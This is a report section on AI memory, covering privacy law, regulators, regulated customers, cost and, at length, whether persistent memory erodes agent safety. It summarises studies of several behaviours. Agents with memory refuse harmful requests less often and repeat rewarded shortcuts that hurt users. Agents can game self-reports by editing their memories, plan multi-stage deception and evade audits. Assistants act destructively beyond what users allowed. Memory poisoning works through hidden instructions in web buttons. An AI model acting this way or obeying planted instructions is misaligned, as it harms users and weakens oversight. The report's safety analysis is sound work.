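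According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Studie*, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* classed 28% of ChatGPT's memory entries as personal data under the GDPR and 7% as specially protected data, such as health information. The share that legally counts as personal data is probably higher, because even a detail that identifies nobody by itself, such as a preference for bullet points, becomes information about an identifiable person once ChatGPT stores it under their account.

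The table sets out the rules that matter most for memory, along with their nearest equivalents in California.

| Rule | What it requires | The difficulty with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, storage limitation | Keep personal data no longer than the purpose needs | "Personalising future chats" has no end date |
| GDPR, data protection by default | Unless the user acts, process and store only what each purpose needs | Vendors can treat memory as part of the service |
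| GDPR, accuracy and correction | Keep data accurate and fix errors on request | Saved notes become outdated, and assistants draw wrong conclusions |
| GDPR, erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs them | The same fact may sit in chats, notes and a profile |
| GDPR, sensitive data | Get explicit consent or meet another narrow condition | Health and religion come up unpredictably in conversation |
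| California, deletion | Delete on request what the business collected from the person | The right may not reach what the assistant inferred |
| California, correction | Correct inaccurate information on request | The user has to know that the information exists |

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, how long a company may keep personal data depends on why it stored the data. If a company recorded a user's knee operation only to plan one holiday, it would have to delete the record after the trip. If it recorded the operation to personalise future conversations, it could argue that it needs the record for as long as the account exists. The GDPR also requires companies to specify their purposes, so a regulator could reject "personalisation" as too vague, though none appears to have done so for an assistant's memory.

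The rule on defaults leads to a similar dispute. A critic could argue that chatbots answered questions for years without memory, so memory should be off by default. A vendor could reply that it now offers a personalised assistant, which can't work without memory. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome depends on how broadly a regulator lets the vendor describe its product.

Vendors have less room to argue about sensitive data. The topics that Anthropic leaves out of Claude's memory by default, including health, race, religion and politics, closely match the GDPR's specially protected categories. Two of the things Claude never saves, government ID numbers and immigration status, appear in California's definition of sensitive information. Anthropic doesn't cite either law as its reason, but the overlap suggests lawyers helped draw up the lists.

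Erasure under the right to erasure can take longer than many users might expect. A company must act without undue delay, and it normally has a month to tell the person what it has done. Jarin and colleagues checked for deleted details after 48 hours, so their findings alone don't show that any vendor broke the law. A vendor would find it harder to defend keeping a detail for several months.

The GDPR's right of access has done more to expose what assistants keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* depended on this right because, as Cornelißen explains, outsiders can't otherwise get ChatGPT's memory data. The paper found that ChatGPT had recorded participants' health details, which the GDPR had not prevented.

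### California and inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone. According to Loomba and Leong, the law may regulate what a system concludes about a user as much as what the user said. This matters more as vendors replace lists of notes with synthesised profiles, which consist largely of inferences.

The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. Suppose a user tells an assistant about their knee operation and it infers that they have limited mobility. The user can ask the company to delete the statement and to correct the inference if it is wrong. It is less certain that they can make the company delete a correct inference. The main vendors let people delete both kinds of memory, so this limit would matter only if a vendor withdrew that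 control or a deletion failed.

California also bars businesses from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. This rule has the same weakness as the European one, since the business writes the disclosure. The state has no general equivalent of the GDPR's rule on defaults. Its law mostly gives people rights they can use after a company has started collecting their data.

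### What regulators have done

The clearest intervention so far came in December 2026 and concerned training, not memory. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages reached through AI agents, but committed not to after talks with the regulator. The commission said such training did not comply with the GDPR. It also got several companies to commit not to train on sensitive data.

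The commission was particularly concerned about people who write to someone with a connected agent. They probably don't know that the agent exists, and they have no setting to change. The same concern applies to memory, since an assistant that reads an email from a user's friend can save a note about that friend. But the commission limited its statement to training, so a company can keep its promise about training and still let its assistant read the mailbox every day and remember what it finds.

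The episode does show that a regulator can change a company's plans without a fine or a court case. The commission says it will keep examining other issues with agents, which could include memory, but so far it seems to have had other priorities. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, has sections on subjects including transparency, data minimisation and children, but no separate section on retention or memory. Europe's regulators as a group have also concentrated on training. The guidelines they adopted jointly in July 2026, described in Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, cover the collection of web pages to train models.

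Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has gone furthest on memory itself. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) advises organisations that use agents to store only the minimum an agent needs to operate. It suggests several measures:

- setting strict deletion deadlines, with a different one for each category of data
- switching persistent memory off by default, or letting users do so, for some kinds of work
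- expiring memory entries that are unused or out of date
- finding and deleting stored passwords and other credentials that the agent no longer needs
- making users or administrators clear out memory periodically.

The AEPD adds that switching memory off is different from typing a request to ignore what the assistant has stored. It also warns that activity logs, which it calls "shadow memory", can build up a record of a person even when the agent's own memory is empty. It therefore recommends that shared components, such as the language model, log where a request came from but not what it contained.

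This is close to a specification for an assistant that forgets. But the AEPD presents these measures as options for organisations, and its document doesn't cover household use. The document gives a Spanish company a reason to ask its supplier for expiry dates, but it doesn't require OpenAI or Google to offer them to ordinary users.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines on language models under its own data protection treaty. Its May 2026 draft warns that memory systems and persistent personalisation "weaken users' control over consent, retention periods, and downstream uses". It also points out that personalised services encourage people to disclose more about themselves, because doing so gets them better answers.

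A revised draft followed in August. It lists the indefinite retention of conversation history among the risks of memory functions, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026). It also recommends limiting an agent's credentials to its assigned task and revoking them when an organisation retires the system. The committee planned to adopt the text in November 2026, but the draft states that the guidelines create no new rights or obligations.

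The UK's regulator, the ICO, has been more tentative. Its January 2026 report on agents sets out its early thinking on data protection, but the ICO says reports in this series are neither guidance nor formal expectations.

### Did the law delay memory in Europe?

Europeans have often received memory features late. In the OpenAI forum thread *When memory will be aviable in Europe?*, miicat_47 (2024) reported getting access to ChatGPT's saved memories on September 5, "without doing any trickery". One forum post is weak evidence, but the date matches OpenAI's announcement of wider availability, which suggests a wait of about four months after the April launch. Gemini's memory took twice as long to reach the UK.

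The best sign that the law changed a product is the 2025 consent prompt that The Decoder reported, because OpenAI showed it only in European countries with the GDPR or a similar law. It is hard to think of another reason why OpenAI would ask people in Norway and Switzerland but not in Canada.

Google's delay in Europe is harder to interpret. Free users in Canada, where the GDPR doesn't apply, also had to wait until 2026 for Gemini's memory, so part of the delay may just reflect a gradual rollout. If lawyers held the launch back, they don't seem to have insisted that memory be off by default, since The Decoder reported that the feature arrived switched on.

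Microsoft's approach also suggests that companies don't think the GDPR prohibits memory that is on by default. It withholds personalisation in consumer Copilot from several countries, none of them in the EU. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have read much the same rules differently, and no regulator appears to have said publicly which of them is right. Until one does, a company that asks for consent out of caution is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

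### Customers who can't accept open-ended memory

Regulated customers have had a more direct effect, because a vendor that wants their business has to sign a contract about their data. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital and a vendor normally sign a business associate agreement before the vendor handles patient information on the hospital's behalf. The agreement sets out how the vendor must protect that information.

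Anthropic withholds Claude's memory from organisations with HIPAA, public-sector or custom retention agreements, and OpenAI's business associate agreement doesn't cover improved memory. Staff must keep patient information out of that memory even if they restrict it to a single project. A hospital that turned the feature on would rely on every doctor to remember the rule in every chat, so most hospitals will probably leave it off.

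Neither company explains these exclusions, but a doctor may discuss 20 patients with the same assistant in a day, and a profile built from those chats could carry one patient's diagnosis into a conversation about another. Business associate agreements also require the vendor to return or destroy patient information when the contract ends, if feasible. To do this, the vendor would have to find every memory that came from a patient's record, including conclusions that don't mention the patient by name.

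Custom retention agreements conflict with the current design of Claude's memory. If a bank has agreed with Anthropic that its chats will be deleted after 30 days, a fact from the first day could still be in use on the 31st, because Claude's memories now outlast the chats they came from. The older version didn't have this problem, and Anthropic's description of it doesn't mention the exclusions that apply to the current one. This suggests that the redesign made memory harder to sell to regulated customers, although it became more useful to ordinary ones.

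Encryption can also limit what an assistant can recall. Some Enterprise customers control the keys that encrypt their data, and their employees can't search past chats in Claude because the content is encrypted. These customers gave up a form of continuity in return for control over who can read their conversations.

A public body may have to keep some records for years and delete others on a fixed date, so it needs a memory that follows its schedule. Regulated customers like this don't necessarily want forgetting for its own sake. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic have excluded the most difficult cases. This protects the patients and citizens whose information is involved, but it puts little pressure on vendors to change the consumer product, because they can give regulated customers and consumers different settings.

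Some business customers have obtained API agreements under which OpenAI stores nothing, which is close to real forgetting. OpenAI can therefore run its models without keeping the conversations, but it doesn't offer this arrangement to people with personal ChatGPT accounts.

### The falling cost of remembering

Computing cost also limited memory. Storing old conversations is cheap because a million words of plain text takes up only about 6 megabytes, roughly the size of two phone photographs. The main expense is running a model over those conversations to build and update a profile, then processing part of that profile again in later conversations.

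ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI needed to cut computing roughly fivefold before it could extend dreaming to free users. At a hypothetical 10 cents per user per month, memory for 900 million users would cost $90 million a month, and a fivefold cut would reduce that to $18 million.

OpenAI used part of the savings to increase memory capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers. Lower costs have therefore led to more people having memory and more memory per person, so cost limits memory less than it did in 2025. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI and applies to one system, but competitors have the same reasons to make their memory cheaper.

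Even when cost limited memory features more than it does now, it didn't lead to much forgetting. OpenAI still stored the chats of free users who didn't have the full feature, and could process them once that became affordable. High costs delayed the use of old conversations but gave the company little reason to delete them.

A related technical limit may last longer. Loomba and Leong cite research showing that models can overlook information in the middle of a long input and can perform worse as the input grows. Anthropic describes this as a limited "attention budget". A vendor therefore has good reason to give the model only a few relevant memories, however cheap computing becomes. But it can do this by searching more selectively, without deleting anything.

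### Assistants that sell privacy

A few companies have made keeping less data their selling point. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025. Proton promised to keep no logs of conversations and to encrypt saved chats so that only the user could open them. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes the user's IP address before passing questions to other companies' models, and its agreements with those companies limit how long they may keep the text. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle. Apple designed the service's servers to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards.

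These designs restrict what the provider can read or keep, but they still allow continuity for the user. Lumo had saved chats from the start, and Duck.ai added a list of recent chats stored on the user's device. With Private Cloud Compute, a phone can hold personal information and send the relevant part with each request. The server keeps none of it after answering, but the user may still feel that the assistant knows them.

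Synthesised memory is harder to build when the provider can't read the user's data. A company can't process chats overnight if it can't decrypt them. It has to do the work on the user's device, or during a conversation while the text is readable. Both options limit how much history the assistant can analyse, which puts these products at a disadvantage against ChatGPT for anyone who wants a detailed profile.

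Storing memory on the device could also bring a company under another set of rules. EU law generally requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. *Memory as cookies?* considers whether this rule, which is behind cookie banners, should also cover AI memory kept on a device. It warns that extending the rule would raise compliance costs and complicate an already crowded set of laws. If regulators did extend it, a company that chose the more private design could face an extra consent requirement.

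Privacy-first assistants don't yet seem popular enough to worry the largest vendors. In Zou's June 2026 survey of American users, 90% named ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as their main assistant. The remaining 10% includes every other assistant, from Copilot, Grok and Meta AI to the privacy-first Lumo and Duck.ai. A count of main assistants would miss anyone who uses a private assistant for sensitive questions and ChatGPT for everything else. Such users would get some of the benefits of forgetting, but OpenAI would keep them as customers and have little reason to change its default.

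## Does default continuity weaken safeguards that rely on temporary agents?

An assistant that starts every task afresh limits how far one mistake or bad habit can spread. Persistent memory, connected accounts and scheduled tasks each remove part of that limit, and lasting access to accounts may matter more than memory. Experiments since 2025 show that accumulated memory can make AI agents behave less safely, though many of them tested agents that work differently from consumer chatbots.

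### The argument for impermanence

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose an agent has a slight unwanted tendency, such as cutting corners to earn a good rating. In one short task, it can do little harm.
2. If the agent keeps its memory, its access to accounts and its running processes, the effects of that tendency can build up from task to task.
3. Ending all three when the task closes limits the build-up.
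4. Products that carry them forward by default remove the limit for anyone who doesn't change the settings.

No single work seems to make the whole argument, but several make parts of it. *Always-On Agents* explains why short tasks are easier to keep safe. If an agent resets after each task, its designer mainly has to check that the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. Once stored information can influence or permit a later action, that check is no longer enough. This is sound reasoning about software, but it doesn't establish that the harm in one task is small, since an agent can delete a company's records in a few seconds.

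DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, explains how memory could let harm build up. An agent can deny a mistake without remembering anything, but to carry out a deception with several stages, it must keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. An agent with memory could also learn when safety audits take place and what they look like. Most of this is reasoning, though DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its thoughts. That scratchpad served a single task, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory between tasks.

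*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the idea of accumulation to whole societies, arguing that many small advances in AI could lead people to lose influence over the systems that run society, even without a sudden breakthrough or an openly hostile machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. These accounts also give only limited support to the case for impermanence, because a society could come to depend just as heavily on assistants that forget everything.

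The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, recommends "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete" and revoking any extra privileges as soon as an agent finishes the subtask that needed them. The guidance applies established security practice to agents and illustrates it with invented scenarios, not experiments.

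Continuity is only partly the default. For someone who changes nothing, it consists mostly of memory, because people still have to connect their accounts and create most scheduled tasks themselves.

### What happens as memory builds up

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether memory erodes an agent's safety training. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through a set of software problems for three rounds, saving strategies as it went. Then they asked it to write harmful code. Without memory, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests. With the saved strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, and nobody had tampered with the memory.

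In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each recording what an agent had done and what feedback it received. Seven leading models handled new requests with one of these histories in context. They repeated whatever had succeeded before, at the expense of the user or the business, in about 72% of cases on average, but never did so without a history. One medical agent offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

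The researchers wrote the histories to tempt the models into bad shortcuts, so the 72% doesn't estimate how often real agents go wrong. They also ran a more natural test, a simulation of 100 customer service conversations. The agent behaved safely until about the 60th, when it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Its behaviour then got much worse. This looks like a sudden change rather than a slight tendency growing slowly, because a single stored experience was enough to cause it. A reset after each conversation would have prevented it.

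A simple warning to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions brought the coding agent's refusal rate back up to only 66.9%.

Ordinary memories can also cause problems, even when they contain no bad examples, but a study can easily blame memory for changes that have another cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first showed this by running an email assistant on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaking confidential information increased over time both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

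The researchers therefore kept the test questions the same and changed only the memory:

1. They gave an assistant the first part of a long stream of office work, such as appointments and prescriptions at a medical practice, and froze its memory.
2. They asked it 40 test questions without letting it store them.
3. They put the same questions to the same model with no memory.
4. They blamed memory for a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the assistant had stored.
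5. They repeated the test after every 200 items of work.

The researchers tested eight memory designs in two invented workplaces. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that favoured recent material stayed mostly between 10% and 20%, regardless of how much work came before. The researchers had picked questions that caused trouble in a pilot, so ordinary questions would produce fewer violations, but the rates also rose with accumulated work when the questions were chosen at random. Shuffling the order of the work didn't remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of stored material was the main cause.

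This method doesn't count cases in which memory prevented a violation. But in a separate comparison on ordinary streams of work, assistants with memory committed more violations overall.

Many of these failures involved facts turning up in the wrong place, and summarising could make them worse. In one case, the assistant had seen emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance and another £25,000. Its memory combined these into a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. ChatGPT's synthesised memory could make similar errors. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a related problem, in which repeated summarising turns a mild preference into a strong one.

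Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that can open files and run programs on a user's computer. Each agent's memory held a note the agent had written about an earlier job, and following the note carelessly would expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (very roughly 15,000 words) of unrelated, harmless notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations became more common as the harmless notes accumulated, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, equivalent to two and six of the 20 test tasks.

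The volume of text may explain part of this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once their input passed 100,000 tokens. If volume is the cause, a very long conversation could have the same effect even with memory turned off.

The evidence for gradual change is weaker than for these sudden or measurable failures. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions without any single step looking wrong. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough order of magnitude. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), models that were well behaved at first stopped following their constraints after breaking them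 was rewarded. Those agents adapted their strategies to rewards, which consumer assistants don't usually do between conversations.

### Planted memories

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory so that they affect later conversations. It can work even on an agent with no unwanted tendency of its own, because the attacker supplies one.

Companies have already tried to plant advertising in assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reported that they were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many assistants stored the instructions or acted on them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes widely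 used lists of software security risks, included this kind of attack, known as memory poisoning, in its top ten for AI agents, citing an attack on Gemini.

Assistants can be very easy to trick into storing false memories about their users. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) did this using outside material such as documents and web pages. Under the conditions most favourable to the attacker, it worked 99.8% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95% on the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6. These figures don't measure harm, but a false memory can lie unused for a while and then influence several later conversations.

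*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing protections against malicious instructions only partly cover memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters that check information as an agent saves it were much less effective against anything subtler than a directly corrupted entry. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes identifying, while the agent is running, which memory is causing a suspicious action.

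Resetting is a more dependable defence, because a planted memory can't reach the next conversation if nothing carries over. This is probably the best-supported argument for impermanence. Resetting doesn't protect the conversation in which the attack occurs, though, and if the assistant can send email, the attack may succeed within that conversation.

### Facts about a user and the goals of an agent

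One objection is that remembering a fact such as "the user is vegetarian" gives an assistant no additional reason to misbehave, because the fact is not a goal. This is a good reason not to apply Shao and colleagues' results directly to ChatGPT. Their agents stored lessons about how to succeed, whereas consumer assistants mostly store facts and preferences.

But facts about a user can change an agent's actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories describing a user as, for example, impatient or careful with money altered the settings an agent chose in tasks where those traits shouldn't matter. A memory that someone likes cheap hotels might lead an agent to choose an inadequate backup plan for their business. Across eight models, such memories worsened the agent's choices 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for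 neutral memories.

Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios to bring out the effect, so these are results from a stress test. They also show agents using poor judgement on the user's behalf, which is a different problem from agents developing their own aims. None of the experiments described here showed an agent using its memory to pursue a hidden goal across many conversations.

The objection is weaker for agents that remember how to do a job. OpenAI's workspace agents, for example, keep what they have learned from earlier work, and this kind of memory is closer to the strategies that Shao and colleagues tested. An employer therefore has more reason to worry about a shared agent's memory than a person does about a chatbot that remembers their diet.

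### What forgetting would destroy

Memory can also make agents safer. DeChant argues that people can't watch everything an agent does, so they will need a record of its actions to monitor it and explain its mistakes. DeChant proposes four principles for getting this benefit without the dangers, and commercial assistants follow some of them better than others.

| DeChant's principle | Main commercial assistants in 2026 |
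|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | Partly. Users can read lists or summaries, but these may be incomplete |
| Users can add and delete memories | Mostly. Some deleted details still surfaced in Jarin and colleagues' audit |
| Memories are separable from the rest of the system | Mostly. Products store them as text outside the model's weights |
| The agent can't edit its memories | No. Assistants write and revise them automatically |

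The last principle matters most for oversight. If an agent reports on its own performance from memory, it could get a better score by changing the memory instead of its behaviour. Even an honest revision can remove evidence. Someone investigating a wrong booking, for example, would need to know what ChatGPT had recorded about the trip before it updated the entry.

Forgetting can also create dangers. When a long task fills the context window, the software may replace earlier text with a summary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* warns that the summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and cites real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' wishes. A full reset could have the same result if a user had told the agent never to email clients without asking, but only in an old chat. An agent that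 forgets between tasks would need to keep such rules somewhere permanent, such as its settings.

### Harm that doesn't depend on memory

In August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user hadn't asked for either change. Wiping the assistant's memory afterwards would not have put the customer back on the list.

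*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) inventoried the kinds of effect one agent could have and found that six of the ten survived a complete reset of its context, including delivered messages and changes to outside services. The inventory covers one agent in one session, and other people might classify the effects differently. Still, an agent with no memory can schedule a job or send an email whose consequences outlast the agent.

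Lasting access also gives attackers more to exploit. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack doesn't depend on the agent's memory. If the permissions had expired after each purchase, the attacker would have had less time and less to steal.

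A permission can stay the same after circumstances change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a scheduled agent may encounter new policies, outdated assumptions, or people its actions didn't affect when it started. This applies to connections that renew silently and to recurring tasks with no end date.

If a vendor could make only memory or access temporary, limiting access would probably prevent more serious harm. But expiring access wouldn't have stopped the gym incident, because the assistant still needed the booking system to do its job. Narrower permissions, or a requirement to ask before affecting another customer, would have been more useful.

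### Logs for overseers and a fresh start for the agent

One possible compromise is for the provider to keep a record of what the agent did, while the agent starts each task without access to that record. DeChant points out that an agent's own past is the easiest information to withhold. An agent that can look up most facts about the world online still can't see its own history unless somebody gives it access.

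The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance supports much of this approach. Besides temporary credentials, it recommends comprehensive logs, separate environments in which agents can't write to those logs, and human review before anyone deletes them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ask how to make such logs tamper-proof and whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. They leave both questions open and focus on businesses, though later work may cover agents for individuals.

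A fixed identity seems better for oversight. If an agent drifts too slowly for any single task to look wrong, an overseer has to compare many tasks and know that the same agent did them. The log can keep a stable name for the agent even if its memory and permissions end after each task.

This compromise addresses the security concerns better than the privacy ones. A complete log contains more about the user than a list of memories, and the 2025 order against OpenAI showed that a court can stop a company from deleting such records. A time limit on logs would help, but would also make older incidents harder to investigate. Logs can also be hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and poorly structured.

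A full reset would also take away what many people value about memory, such as not having to explain a disability again. The experiments suggest that vendors could reduce some of the risk by giving memories expiry dates instead. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, the design that favoured recent material stayed relatively safe as its history grew.

The same researchers built a monitor that checks an assistant's retrieved memories before it answers. If the memories look risky, the assistant can discard them or answer without memory. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical scenario and 98% in a university one. Judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so users would sometimes lose personalisation needlessly.

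ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats already come close to the compromise. They use existing memories without adding to them, though OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for a limited time. A false memory planted earlier could still affect the conversation, and any connected accounts stay connected when it ends.
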